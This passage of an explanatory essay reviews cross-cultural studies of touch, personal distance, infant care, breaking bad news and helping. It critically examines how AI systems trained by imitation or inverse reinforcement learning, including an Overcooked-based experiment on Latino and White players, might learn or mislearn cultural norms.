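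Only 6% of Romanian respondents had stroked their partner and none had stroked their child, although 92% had kissed their partner and 88% had hugged their child. The country's diversity scores match these numbers, so they are not a misprint. Translation may explain them. Local teams translated the questionnaire and a second person translated it back, but this check can miss a word that has the right dictionary meaning and the wrong associations. If the Romanian word for stroking sounded sexual or odd, people would have answered no.

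Part of the published table also seems to be misprinted, with the column for hugging a partner shifted by one row. It gives 95.9% for Pakistan, where only 83.8% of people had touched their partner in any way. The other results for Peru, the next country in the table, imply that 95.9% is Peru's figure. Anyone setting a machine's behaviour from these numbers should use the published raw data instead.

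### How well nationality predicts a person

The touch survey also measured how much of the difference between individuals has to do with their country. The differences have two parts, the variance between country averages and the variance among people within a country. The between-country share of variance is

between ÷ (between + within)

Differences between countries accounted for 24.4% of the variation in the diversity of touch with a partner, 13.9% with a female friend, 13.6% with a male friend and 7.0% with one's child. This share would be 100% if everyone in a country behaved alike and countries differed, and 0% if all countries had the same average.

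Without information about a person, a system's best prediction of how many types of touch they use with a partner is the overall average. Using the average for the person's country instead reduces the average squared error by 24.4%. The typical size of the errors falls by only about 13%, because the square root of 0.756 is 0.87. This reduction is about 7% for touch with friends and less than 4% for touch with children.

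Knowing a person's country also helps prediction more in some countries than in others. A system that assumed no Pole had touched a male friend that week would be right 71% of the time, and one that assumed every Mexican had would be right 88% of the time. In Estonia, the better of these two assumptions would be right 59% of the time, only slightly better than a coin toss.

These shares may be too low as a measure of people's habits, because a person who often hugs friends may by chance not have done so in a single week. When 145 people in a pilot study answered the questionnaire twice, four weeks apart, their answers correlated at only 0.63. Such fluctuations count as differences between individuals. If the same correlation held in every country, the country would account for about a third of the stable differences in touch between partners, instead of a quarter.

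Other problems push the shares up. Translation errors, like the probable one in Romania, count as differences between countries, as do differences in who took part. Up to half of each country's sample could be students, who are young, and younger people reported more diverse touch. The 24.4% is therefore the share associated with country for any reason, including culture.

Labelling pooled data by country would therefore leave most of the variation in touch unexplained. Country averages still matter to a developer who has to choose one default for a whole country. For example, a robot that applied German norms in Belgium would wrongly predict the behaviour of most people it met.

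### Evidence of similarity

People in different countries may also follow the same underlying rule. In *Cross-cultural similarity in relationship-specific social touching*, Suvilehto, Nummenmaa and colleagues (2019) asked people in Britain and Japan to colour in the parts of a body outline that particular relatives, friends and strangers could touch. They analysed drawings from 386 British and 255 Japanese people, measuring how much of the outline each person had coloured.

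In both countries, people let those they felt closer to touch more of their body. Partners could touch almost anywhere, while strangers could touch only the hands. How pleasant people found someone's touch explained 11.3% of the variance in the coloured area, the strength of the emotional bond 8.6%, and culture 0.4%.

This is far below the 24.4% in the touch survey, but the two figures measure different things. The touch survey recorded what people in 38 countries had done, while the body maps show what people in two countries would allow. Suvilehto and colleagues also included pleasantness in their model. The British found touch from almost everyone more pleasant than the Japanese did, so part of any cultural difference may have been counted as an effect of pleasantness.

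The total area also hides differences in location, because they partly cancel out when added up. More Japanese people allowed female relatives to touch their legs and bottom, while more British people allowed their mothers and female friends to touch their faces. Japanese women also distinguished more sharply between men and women than the other groups did. A machine could therefore learn from British people that people allow more touch from those they are close to, which is also true in Japan, and still touch a Japanese person in the wrong place.

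### Before and during the pandemic

Preferences can also change quickly within a country. *COVID-19 and Social Distancing* (Croy, Heller and colleagues, 2024) compared two international surveys with nearly 14,000 participants in total. The first survey took place two years before the pandemic and the second in May and June 2021, when infection rates had fallen. Preferred distances were 54% larger in the second survey. They had grown in every country and for every type of relationship, and most among people who felt vulnerable to disease.

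Participants in the second survey reported more touch, even though they wanted more space. Croy and colleagues did not expect this, and suggest that people may have wanted both to protect themselves and to support others. Another possibility is that people who met fewer friends kept seeing the ones they were closest to. Either way, a system that had learned only about distance would have wrongly predicted less touch.

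The change had already appeared by April and May 2020, when Hromatko and colleagues gave the drawing task to 684 Croatians during a strict lockdown. They compared the results with the Croatian figures from the earlier survey.

| Person approaching | Before the pandemic | Spring 2020 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 109 cm | 142 cm | 31% |
| Acquaintance | 90 cm | 112 cm | 25% |
| Close person | 76 cm | 83 cm | 10% |

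In spring 2020, the average distance Croatians preferred to keep from strangers was about the same as Romania's before the pandemic, which was the largest in the world survey. The standard deviation almost doubled, from 29 to 56 cm, so the average had become a worse guide to any one person's preference. The two samples contained different people, and the researchers recruited the second online. But those differences are unlikely to explain such a large increase, especially since Croy and colleagues found an increase in every country they studied.

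The Croatian study also compared mainlanders with islanders. The two groups share a language, a religion and a government. Islanders wanted more distance from strangers, but not from acquaintances or people close to them. The difference was small. Where people lived accounted for less than 1% of the variation, and their fear of germs and anxiety about COVID-19 mattered more. Still, the study shows that a norm can vary between places in one country, and can vary for strangers alone.

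A developer should therefore give the date of a recording as much weight as the place. Pedestrians who kept two metres apart in 2020 were partly following public health rules. A robot that learned from them would keep a distance that may have suited nobody a few years later, and the surveys do not show how far preferences have returned to what they were before the pandemic.

### What people answer and what they do

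Participants in the surveys reported their own preferences or behaviour, and researchers did not observe them. Sorokowska and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferred distances may differ from the ones they choose in practice. The drawing left out details that matter in real encounters, including the stranger's sex. Each person also marked all three distances together, which may have led them to exaggerate the differences. The task concerned a conversation, so the results do not show how close people are willing to pass each other on a pavement.

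The method can even reverse a ranking. In *Cultural and relational factors in interpersonal distance regulation*, Iandolo, López de la Nieta and colleagues (2026) had 305 students in Spain, Italy and Japan watch a robot, a boy, a girl, a man, a woman and an elderly woman walk towards them on a laptop. The students pressed a key when a figure came too close. The Japanese students stopped the figures latest, although Hall's theory predicts that they would stop them earliest. They left an average of 7.3 units of screen distance, compared with 7.7 for the Italians and 8.4 for the Spaniards.

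The Japanese sample was 70% men and the Italian sample was 69% women, although men and women within each country did not differ significantly. The Japanese students studied medicine and the Italians studied psychology. Iandolo and colleagues suggest that norms about closeness may not carry over from in-person meetings to a screen, where a figure has no warmth or smell and cannot touch anyone. They do not conclude that Japanese people like others to stand close. If they are right, a developer who collects preferences on a screen could build a robot that stands too close to people in Japan.

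*Is cultural context the crucial touch?* (Hewitt, Besharati and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between attitudes and reactions in an experiment with real touch. Experimenters hidden behind a screen used a make-up brush to stroke the forearms and palms of 21 women in Johannesburg and 15 in Liverpool, while electrode caps recorded the women's brain activity. On a 0–100 scale combining liking, wanting, comfort and pleasantness, the South Africans rated the touch 77 on average and the British women 62. The South Africans also found it much less intense.

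Yet on a questionnaire, the South Africans had expressed less positive attitudes to touch from unfamiliar people, scoring 2.8 out of 5 compared with 3.4 for the British women. Someone who had seen only these scores would have predicted the opposite of the laboratory result. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the South African women felt safe in the laboratory, whereas the questionnaire may have made them think of strangers elsewhere in a country where violence between people is common.

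In two of the three frequency bands of brain activity recorded, responses to stroking on the palm and the arm also differed more clearly in the South African women than in the British women. But the two laboratories used different recording equipment. A different experimenter also did all the stroking in each country, so what looks like a cultural difference could be a difference between the experimenters. With 36 women in all, the study is stronger evidence that people's attitudes to touch can differ from their reactions to it than that South Africans enjoy touch more.

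Some outside evidence links the survey answers to behaviour. Gokmen and colleagues compared preferred distances in 40 countries with how fast COVID-19 spread there up to 7 April 2020. It spread more slowly where people preferred more distance from strangers, and this preference accounted for 19% of the variance between countries. But the analysis did not adjust for testing, lockdowns or anything else that affected the number of recorded cases, so the link may not be causal.

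Direct observation is more convincing, though it covers few countries. In the studies that Sorokowska and colleagues cite in their touch survey, researchers saw couples in the United States touch each other less often than couples in Italy, and Greek and Italian pairs touch more than Dutch ones. The survey results follow the same pattern. Italian respondents used 89% of the four types of touch with their partners and Greeks 88%, compared with 58% in the Netherlands and 48% in the United States. But researchers can observe only some of what couples do, and much affectionate touch happens at home.

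## Studies of how people care for children, patients and the old

Heidi Keller, a German psychologist, and her colleagues filmed mothers of newborns at home in two places, asking them to play with their babies as they normally would. Nso farmers in north-western Cameroon held their babies close. Middle-class mothers in the German city of Münster held theirs less and spent a growing share of the time looking them in the face. Mothers in both places thought what they did was good for the baby.

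The aim of care is what carers want to achieve, such as a thriving baby or a patient who does not face bad news alone. The local form of care is what people in a particular community usually do to achieve that aim. Recordings capture the form, so a system that copies them may seem neglectful or intrusive in communities where people care just as much but show it differently.

### Holding babies and facing them

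For *Developing patterns of parenting in two cultural communities* (2011), Keller, Borke and colleagues filmed 20 mothers in Münster in 1993 and 30 Nso mothers in a village in 2002. They recorded each mother with her baby for about ten minutes a week during the baby's first 12 weeks, then split the recordings into ten-second intervals. They counted an interval as body contact if at least both of the baby's legs touched the mother for half of it or more. They counted it as face-to-face contact if, for at least half of it, the mother had placed herself where the baby could easily look into her eyes. An interval could count as both.

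In the first week, the two groups had similar amounts of face-to-face contact. It then rose among the Germans and fell among the Nso, who had more body contact throughout. The group a mother belonged to accounted for 42% of the variance in face-to-face contact and 47% in body contact. In the 45-country touch survey, country accounted for only 7% of the variance in touch with one's own child. One reason for the difference is that Keller and colleagues deliberately chose two very different groups. Another is that the survey counted types of touch over a week, which is a poor measure of how long parents held their children.

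The German mothers also talked more about what the baby wanted, felt or preferred, while the Nso mothers talked more about other people and proper behaviour. Slate (2013) reports that Keller showed mothers from each group footage of the other, and that neither group was impressed.

Parents also disagree about where a baby should sleep. *Cultural Variation in Infants' Sleeping Arrangements* (Morelli, Rogoff and colleagues, 1992) compared 14 Mayan families with 18 middle-class families in the United States. All the Mayan children slept in their mothers' beds into toddlerhood. None of the American newborns regularly did, although 15 slept near their mothers until they were three to six months old, when most moved to a separate room. The Mayan parents said they slept with their children because they valued closeness.

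These samples are small, and culture is not the only difference between the groups. In a commentary published with Keller's study, the psychologist William Bukowski pointed out that the German mothers had 14.3 years of schooling on average and the Nso mothers 8.2. All the German babies were also first children, compared with a third of the Nso babies. Another commentator, Patricia Greenfield, defended the comparison, arguing that schooling, city life and wealth usually come together and push parents in the same direction.

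Their disagreement matters to anyone deciding where a system can be used. If schooling explains most of the difference, a robot trained in Münster might suit university graduates in Cameroon better than some families in rural Germany. But schooling and farming are unlikely to explain everything. In *The Cultural Organization of Infants' Sleep*, Kawasaki, Nugent and colleagues found that babies in both the Japanese city of Nagasaki and the rural islands nearby slept very close to their parents for their first three years. Farming societies also differ from one another. In *Ecocultural Effects on Early Infant Care*, Keller, Abels and colleagues (2005) observed daily care among the Nso, Rajput families in India and middle-class Germans, and found three distinct styles.

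### Where the measures come from

Researchers have to decide what counts as good care before they can score it. A common choice is "sensitivity", which the psychologist Mary Ainsworth defined as noticing a baby's signals, reading them correctly and responding promptly and appropriately. By this standard, a good mother follows the baby's lead, but Nso mothers think they know what is best for the baby and should take the lead.

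In *Maternal Interactional Quality in Two Cultural Environments* (2009), Yovsi, Kärtner and colleagues therefore built a second scale from Nso ideas of good parenting. It measures "responsive control", which means staying physically close and emotionally involved while directing and training the baby. They used both nine-point scales to score 20 mothers from Münster and 30 Nso mothers, apparently the same women as in Keller's study.

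| Scale and baby's age | German mothers | Nso mothers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, 4 weeks | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| Sensitivity, 12 weeks | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| Responsive control, 4 weeks | 4.8 | 7.1 |
| Responsive control, 12 weeks | 4.2 | 7.0 |

The groups scored similarly on the Western scale, and after adjustment for schooling the overall difference was too small to rule out chance. On the Nso scale, where 3 means "poor" and 5 means "standard", the German mothers scored much lower. A developer who used the Nso scale to select demonstrations of good care would discard most of the German recordings. Yovsi and colleagues had not yet tested whether responsive control produces the obedient and responsible children that Nso parents want, so the scale measures only what Nso parents value.

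Psychologists still argue about whether one definition of sensitivity could cover both groups. Judi Mesman and colleagues proposed that it means "providing for infant needs". *The myth of universal sensitive responsiveness* (2018), a reply that Keller co-wrote, rejects this and argues that standards of care have to be based on local beliefs and practices. The broad definition probably describes something parents everywhere want, but it would not help a machine much because it leaves open what a baby needs. Parents' longer-term aims also differ, since the Germans want independent children and the Nso want obedient ones. They clearly share only the more general aim that the child should do well.

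Even babies' reactions depend partly on where they are raised. *A cross-cultural comparison of the development of the social smile* (Wörmann, Holodynski and colleagues, 2012) compared 20 mothers from Münster and 24 Nso mothers with their babies. At six weeks, mothers and babies in both groups smiled at each other for similar, very short times, but at 12 weeks those in Münster smiled at each other more. Nso mothers do not expect babies to express pleasure until they are about seven months old. A system that learned in Münster to treat smiles as a sign of good care would therefore underrate the care that a contented Nso baby receives.

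Observation is better than a questionnaire for training a machine, because it shows both what people do and what they are responding to. Kärtner, Keller and Yovsi (2010), in *Mother-Infant Interaction During the First 3 Months*, recorded how mothers reacted when their babies made sounds without being distressed. As the babies grew, German mothers responded more by looking and less by touching, while Nso mothers' responses did not change in this way. Behaviour cloning copies this kind of pairing between a situation and an action.

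The setting affects how mothers behave on film. *Mother-Infant Interactions at Home and in a Laboratory Setting* compared films of 338 German and Nso mothers with their babies. The cultural difference appeared in both settings and was larger in the laboratory, where Nso mothers became more active and German mothers seemed inhibited. Keller's team filmed only when babies were awake, fed and not crying, and Yovsi's team left out intervals with crying or prolonged fussing. A robot trained on this footage would have no examples of how mothers in either society comfort a crying baby.

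### Whether to tell a patient

Doctors and families also disagree about what to tell someone who is dying. For *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995), Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues interviewed 800 people aged 65 or over, 200 from each of four ethnic groups, at 31 centres for the elderly in Los Angeles County. They described a patient with incurable cancer that had spread, and asked what the doctor should tell the patient and who should decide about life support.

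| Group | Tell the patient about the cancer | Tell the patient that they will probably die | Patient should decide about life support |
|---|---|---|---|
| European American | 87% | 69% | 65% |
| African American | 88% | 63% | 60% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 48% | 41% |
| Korean American | 47% | 35% | 28% |

At least 90% of each group wanted the doctor to tell the family. Most Korean Americans (57%) also wanted the family to decide about life support, as did 45% of Mexican Americans. Blackhall and colleagues call this view family-centred because it makes relatives responsible for hearing the bad news and making the hard choices. People who hold it may see autonomy as a burden on someone already ill. *Cultural Diversity at the End of Life* (2005), guidance for American family doctors, explains that people in many Asian and Native American cultures want doctors to promote a patient's welfare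 by encouraging hope, even in terminal illness. Someone who withholds a diagnosis and someone who reveals it may both be trying to protect the patient.

Knowing a person's ethnic group helps less than the table might suggest. Always telling the patient about the cancer would go against the views of 28% of the people interviewed. Following the majority in each group would go against the views of 27%, because it would change what happens only for Korean Americans, who were almost evenly divided. Following each group's majority helps more in deciding whether to tell patients that they will probably die, where it cuts the share who would disagree from 46% to 38%.

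Views also differed widely within groups. Among Mexican Americans who used more English and had more contact with "Anglos", 83% wanted the patient to know about the cancer, compared with 60% of the rest. Among Korean Americans, 25% of those aged 81 or over wanted this, compared with 52% of those who were younger. Only 52% of Jewish European Americans wanted doctors to tell patients that they would probably die, close to the figure for Mexican Americans.

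American doctors once followed the opposite norm. Blackhall and colleagues cite a 1961 survey in which 90% of doctors did not tell patients that they had cancer. In a 1979 repeat of the survey, 97% had a policy of telling them. A system trained on American hospital records from 1961 would have learned to conceal the diagnosis. The Los Angeles survey is three decades old and recorded opinions about an imaginary patient, so it may be a poor guide to what the same families would do today.

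### Offering help or waiting for a request

Adults in distress do not always ask for help, and people differ in whether they offer it unasked. *Culture and Social Support* (Kim, Sherman and Taylor, 2008) reviews studies in which Asians and Asian Americans reported seeking less support than European Americans did. Concern about relationships, such as fear of worrying others or losing face, best explained the difference.

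One study in the review used a hidden camera to observe couples. One partner had to prepare a speech while the other worked on an easy or a difficult puzzle. Asian Americans asked for more help when their partner had the easy puzzle, whereas European Americans asked equally often in both cases. A system that learned only from cases with the difficult puzzle could wrongly infer that the Asian Americans did not want help.

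Kim and colleagues distinguish explicit support, which involves talking about the problem, from implicit support, the comfort of thinking about or being with others without discussing it. In another experiment, students did a writing exercise before a stressful speech and arithmetic test. Some wrote a letter asking people close to them for advice and support, some wrote about a group they felt close to, and others wrote about something neutral. Asian Americans reported less stress and had lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol after writing about their group than after writing the letter. European Americans showed the opposite pattern. For each group, the exercise that suited them less seemed to be worse than the neutral one. Nobody received any help, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about how a carer should behave. Still, it suggests that a chatbot that urges every unhappy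 user to talk about the problem could make some of them feel worse.

Hashimoto, Ohashi and Yamaguchi (2022), in *Solicitation matters*, asked 118 students in Japan and 52 European American students whether they would support someone close to them who had experienced a very stressful event. If the person had not explicitly asked for support, 33% of the Japanese and 88.5% of the Americans said they would give it, but almost everyone in both groups said they would if asked.

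In comments reported by Medical Xpress (2022), Hashimoto attributes the Japanese students' hesitation to the lack of a clear request. On this account, an observer who judged altruism by how often people help unasked would be wrong to conclude that these students cared less. When the question did not mention whether the person had asked for help, 88% of them said that they would help. Telling them that there had been no request may have led them to think that the person did not want help.

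The local way of helping people does not always help them well. Mojaverian and Kim found that Asian Americans reported better outcomes from support they had not asked for than from support they had requested, while European Americans showed little difference (*Interpreting a Helping Hand*, 2013). If the same is true in Japan, which the study did not test, some people there would benefit from help that their friends hesitate to offer. Hashimoto wants to encourage Japanese people to help when they see a need, and a machine that copied their restraint would work against that aim.

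### Two recordings of a frightened patient

Suppose a hospital wants to train an AI assistant to talk to patients and their relatives, and has two recordings of good care. In each, an old man is frightened, and tests have just found a cancer his doctors cannot cure. In the first, the doctor tells the man and his daughter together, and the man chooses his treatment. In the second, the doctor tells the man's daughter in the corridor. She and her brother choose the treatment, then sit with their father and talk about his grandchildren.

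| | First recording | Second recording |
|---|---|---|
| The patient learns the diagnosis | Yes | No |
| The family learns the diagnosis | Yes | Yes |
| Who chooses the treatment | The patient | His children |
| The patient is calmer by evening | Yes | Yes |

An assistant that copied the first recording would tell the second man what his children had decided to keep from him. One that copied the second would discuss the first man's illness without his knowledge. If the hospital pooled many recordings of both kinds in equal numbers without labels, the assistant might tell half its patients about their illness, regardless of what each wanted.

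Inverse reinforcement learning could do better by looking for a reward that explains both recordings. Both doctors' actions leave the family informed and the patient calmer. But an assistant that pursued only these results could tell families bad news and hide it from every patient, including the first man, who wanted to know. The shared aim must therefore include respecting the patient's wishes, and neither recording shows how the doctor knew them.

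Blackhall and colleagues advise doctors to ask patients whether they want to receive information and make decisions themselves or leave both to their family. An assistant trained on the two recordings would not learn to do this, because neither doctor asks. The hospital would need recordings of doctors asking this, preferably before the tests, since a patient who is asked afterwards may guess the result.

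## An experiment in which AI agents learned from two cultural groups

*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether IRL could detect a difference in how readily two cultural groups help others. A machine may miss such a difference if people within each group vary too much, or if it picks up something else in the recordings of their behaviour. The researchers recorded White and Latino adults in the United States playing an online cooking game and trained one AI agent, a program that chooses its own actions, on each group's play. They then compared the rewards that the two agents had learned for sharing. The team had posted an earlier version in 2023 as *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*.

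### Earlier studies of sharing by children

The researchers expected Latino adults to share more, partly because of earlier work with infants. In *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation*, Barragan, Brooks and Meltzoff (2020) had 19-month-olds watch a man drop pieces of fruit onto a tray. Of the 48 infants who saw him reach for the fruit and fail to get it, 23 handed him at least one piece. Only one of another 48 did so when he tossed the fruit onto the tray on purpose and did not reach for it. Half of the infants came to the laboratory shortly before a meal, and 9 of the 24 in this group who saw him reach still gave him fruit.

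Infants from Latino or Asian families, whom the researchers grouped together, gave fruit in more of the trials. But only six of the 96 infants were Latino and four were Asian (another 14 were multiracial). Barragan and colleagues urged caution about this result because the sample was small, they had not asked about income, and families who visit laboratories are not typical.

Later accounts left out the caution. Cortes Barragan, Brooks and colleagues (2024) describe Latino infants as more prosocial, meaning more inclined to help others. They cite the fruit study and *Human infants can override possessive tendencies to share valued items with others* (Barragan and Meltzoff, 2021), a study of 96 more infants that again linked sharing to sociocultural factors.

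Research on older children and adults also supports the expectation. In *The Socialization of Cultural Values and the Development of Latin American Prosociality*, Cortes Barragan and Meltzoff (2025) reviewed 60 papers with more than 12,000 participants and identified five Latin American values that may encourage helping. One is *acomedirse*, which means noticing where help would be useful and giving it without being asked. They also stress that Latin Americans are not a homogeneous group. The usual contrast between interdependent Latin Americans and independent European Americans is also too simple, since both groups value being unique, according to *Self-Enhancement in Latin America*.

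### Onions, soup and hidden bots

Oliveira and colleagues recruited 190 White and 110 Latino adults online in 2021 and 2022. The participants played a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a commercial video game about running a kitchen. Each player controlled a chef who put three onions in a pot, poured the cooked soup into a bowl and delivered it for 10 points. Each round lasted 60 seconds.

Two chefs worked in separate halves of the kitchen. The chef on the left had onions close to the stove, while the one on the right had to walk much further for them. The left-hand chef could help by putting an onion on a square between the two halves, called the "cooperation bridge", but this took time away from making soup. Participants did not know that the right-hand chef was always a bot.

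| Round | Participant's side | What the bot did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left (near the onions) | Called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed |
| 2 | Right (far from the onions) | Left onions on the bridge for a random half of the participants, and never shared with the rest |
| 3 | Left | Called for help, as in round 1 |

Because the bot called for help, the game measured how people respond to a request and did not test *acomedirse*, which means helping without being asked. Players who shared lost points but no money, since the researchers paid a fixed amount whatever the score. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the difference between the groups larger than it would be with money at stake.

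### How much the groups differed

In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21. A common way to judge such a gap is to divide it by the typical spread within the groups, which gives a measure called Cohen's *d*:

spread = √[(189 × 0.21² + 109 × 0.28²) ÷ 298] ≈ 0.24

*d* = (0.24 − 0.14) ÷ 0.24 ≈ 0.42

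If sharing followed a bell curve in each group, a *d* of 0.42 would mean that a randomly chosen Latino participant shared more than a randomly chosen White one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. This is only a rough guide, because sharing cannot have followed a bell curve. The standard deviations are larger than the averages and nobody could share a negative amount, so many people must have shared little.

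The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but cultural group accounted for only about 4% of the variance in sharing. In the University of Washington article *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Joseph (2025) calls altruism "far more pronounced" among the Latino participants, which is hard to reconcile with how much the two groups overlapped.

Part of the gap probably reflects gender. Men shared more than women in the first round, and the White sample was 78% female, compared with 52% for the Latino sample. Oliveira and colleagues report that the effect of gender was twice as large as that of cultural group. If the two effects add up, the different mix of men and women would explain about a third of the gap between the groups. The cultural difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for gender, age and politics. But they trained the agents on the unadjusted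 recordings, so some of the difference the agents learned between Latino and White players may be a difference between men and women.

### The effect of being helped

Participants who received onions from the bot in round 2 at least doubled their own sharing in round 3, while those who received none shared about as much as before. If the first group started near the overall average of 0.18 onions per soup, one minute of receiving help raised their sharing by at least 0.18, well above the 0.10 gap between the cultural groups. By round 3, that gap was no longer statistically significant.

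The researchers chose at random whom the bot would help, so they can conclude that its help caused the increase. They cannot draw the same conclusion about culture, because people in the two groups may differ in many other ways.

A developer who had recorded only round 3 could easily have misread the players' culture, because White players who had just received help may well have shared more than Latino players who had not. Oliveira and colleagues avoided this by training the agents only on round 1. But outside an experiment, developers rarely know what happened to people just before a recording. If people in one town share more because their neighbours have recently helped them, a machine could learn the effect of their circumstances as if it were a lasting value.

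It is also unclear why the help had this effect. People may have wanted to return a favour or follow an example, or they may simply have learned what the bridge was for. These explanations predict different behaviour towards a new partner who has never helped anyone.

### From recordings to a reward function

Oliveira and colleagues cut the first-round recordings into short pieces called traces. Each trace began when a player picked up an onion and ended when the player put it in the pot or on the bridge. The researchers removed moments when the player stood still, which left 2,958 traces. In 476 of them, or 16%, the player gave the onion away.

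These counts do not fit the averages reported for the two groups. The other 2,482 onions were enough for about 827 soups, so participants must have shared at least 0.58 onions per soup overall. The reported averages of 0.24 and 0.14 are closer to the share of all onions that players gave away, so the measure may be mislabelled. The averages may instead leave out generous players who never delivered a soup. Neither explanation would necessarily change which group shared more.

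The researchers made four training sets, containing the Latino traces, the White traces, the altruistic traces and the non-altruistic traces. The last two produced extreme agents for comparison. At every step of a trace, the program described the game with 18 numbers:

| What the numbers describe | How many |
|---|---|
| The chef's position relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove | 6 |
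| The direction the chef is facing | 4 |
| Where the chef is on the shortest path to the stove, if carrying an onion | 4 |
| Whether there is an onion on the bridge, there are onions in the pot, the chef has an onion, and the other chef has an onion | 4 |

A small neural network with 200 hidden units turned these 18 numbers into a single reward. The model of Pittsburgh taxi drivers gave each feature one fixed weight, but a network can also learn combinations of features. For example, standing near the bridge could be worth more when the chef is holding an onion.

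Training otherwise followed the maximum-entropy method of the taxi study. In each round, an artificial player practised until it was good at collecting the reward the network assigned. The program then compared how often this player and the people visited each state. If people took an onion to the bridge in 16 of every 100 traces and the artificial player did so in only 5, the program would adjust the network to raise the reward for that state, so that the next artificial player would reach it more often.

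The researchers chose the 18 numbers by hand, which limited what the network could learn. None of the numbers recorded the scores, the time left or whether anyone had helped the player before. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the rewards may implicitly capture fairness, since the participant had the better kitchen. But the network could not distinguish a player who shared because the other chef was losing from one who shared regardless of the score.

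### What the agents learned

To compare the agents, the researchers calculated a sharing ratio:

sharing ratio = average reward per step on a sharing path ÷ average reward per step on a cooking path

The researchers took both kinds of path from the human traces and rescaled the rewards before calculating the ratio. A higher ratio means the agent's reward function favours sharing more. The altruistic agent had the highest ratio, followed by the agents trained on Latino players, White players and non-altruistic traces. Both cultural groups' reward functions gave a high value to onions in the pot, which is the goal of the game. The function learned from Latino players gave more reward when there was an onion on the bridge or the other chef had one.

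This ratio compares rewards, not the number of onions the agents gave away. The University of Washington says the agent trained on Latino data gave away more onions. The ratio supports this only indirectly, because one agent can assign a higher reward to sharing than another does and still choose to cook.

Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that simple imitation could also have reproduced each group's average behaviour in the original kitchen. Their case for IRL therefore depends on how the agents did in six new layouts, where they used the learned rewards without further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of the layouts, more steps in two and about the same number in one. The agent trained on Latino players had the higher sharing ratio in all six.

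The six results are not independent, since they all compare the same two reward functions. No people played in the new layouts, so the test shows that the difference between the agents persisted, but not that either agent shared as much as its group would have. The researchers also did not test an agent trained by imitation in these layouts, so the size of IRL's advantage over imitation is unknown.

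### From onions to money

A more ambitious test used a game called "keep or donate". The agent starts with 5 units of money and another player starts with 2. At each of 100 steps, both lose 1 unit with probability 0.8 or 2 units with probability 0.2, and the agent decides whether to give 1 unit to the other player. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the agent receives 5, 10 or 15 units and the other player receives 2.

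The agent's average income, about 1.25 units per step, barely covers its average expenses of 1.2. The other player earns only about 0.25 per step and would be broke most of the time without donations.

The researchers applied two rewards from the cooking game to money. They treated "other agent has onion" as a case of "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" as a case of "I have the resource".

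| Agent | Reward when the other player has money | Reward when the agent has money |
|---|---|---|
| Non-altruistic | 0 | 1 |
| Trained on White players | 0.08 | 1 |
| Trained on Latino players | 0.27 | 1 |
| Fully altruistic | 1 | 1 |

The researchers also added a 1-point penalty when the agent ran out of money. Over 100,000 practice games, the agent then learned by trial and error when to donate.

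A simplified calculation shows how the weights affect an agent's choices. If a donation keeps the other player out of poverty for one step, it is worth 0.27 points to the agent trained on Latino players and 0.08 to the one trained on White players. Either agent loses 2 points for a step without money, counting the missed reward of 1 and the penalty. Donating therefore raises the first agent's expected score if it increases the risk of such a step by less than 13.5 percentage points. For the second agent, the limit is 4 percentage points.

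As expected from this calculation, the agent trained on Latino players donated more often. Both agents gave more when they had plenty of money and the other player had run out. The results held when the researchers doubled the length of the game or changed the chances of a large expense.

However, an agent with a larger reward for the other player having money can be expected to donate more, wherever that reward came from. It is uncertain whether a reward for onions carries over to money, and the researchers made that link by hand. Their choice of features is debatable. For example, they could have matched "I have the resource" to the chef holding an onion instead of to onions in the pot. Each trace also ended when the player put the onion down, before the bot could pick it up, so the reward of 0.27 for the other chef having an onion is only an indirect sign that players wanted the bot to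 receive one.

The rewards also differ proportionally more than the behaviour does. Latino participants shared about 1.7 times as much as White participants, but the reward of 0.27 is more than three times the reward of 0.08. This is not necessarily an error, because rewards and behaviour need not rise at the same rate. But the researchers trained only one reward function for each group, so it is hard to know how much another training run or sample would change these numbers.

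No human group played keep or donate, so the experiment shows that learned weights can carry over to a new game, but not that they predict how Latino or White people would play it. Oliveira and colleagues propose recruiting people from both groups to find out. They write that the agents would be culturally misaligned if their donations did not match those of the people.

### The Maasai trust game

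Oliveira and colleagues cite an experiment in Kenya as a reason to doubt that one game can capture a culture's values. In *The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game*, Cronk (2007) had 100 Maasai men play the game in 50 pairs. Both players started with 100 shillings, about a day's wage. The first could give any amount to the second, Cronk tripled it, and the second could give any amount back.

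In half of the games, Cronk's assistant added one sentence to the instructions: "This is an *osotua* game." *Osotua* literally means "umbilical cord" and refers to a lasting bond between people who ask each other only for what they need. They freely give that much but no more, and the gifts create no debt.

| | No added sentence | "This is an *osotua* game" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of money the first player gave | 38.0% | 30.8% |
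| Share of money the second player returned | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Return the first player expected | 90 shillings | 64 shillings |

Mentioning *osotua*, one of the most important bonds in Maasai life, made the men give less. A machine that measured generosity by the amount given would infer that *osotua* makes people selfish, but the smaller gifts may reflect the restraint it calls for. In the games that mentioned *osotua*, second players also returned a larger share to men who had given them less, which did not happen in the other games.

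The study was small, and the drop in first players' giving, taken alone, could be due to chance. Cronk also assigned the sentence by order of arrival, so the two sets of men may have differed. Even so, a reward function learned from the ordinary games would probably have predicted too much giving in the *osotua* games, even though all the players came from the same community.

Replacing onions with money could cause a similar problem. Archambault, Kalenscher and De Laat (2019) studied sharing among the Maasai with the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how much to give. How much people shared depended on what they were sharing and how socially close they were to the recipient.

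How people play games can still reveal something about their culture. *Economic man in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports experiments in 15 small-scale societies, where people's play often resembled their everyday dealings with one another. The Maasai result suggests that play also depends on which of those dealings the game brings to mind.

### Limits and follow-up

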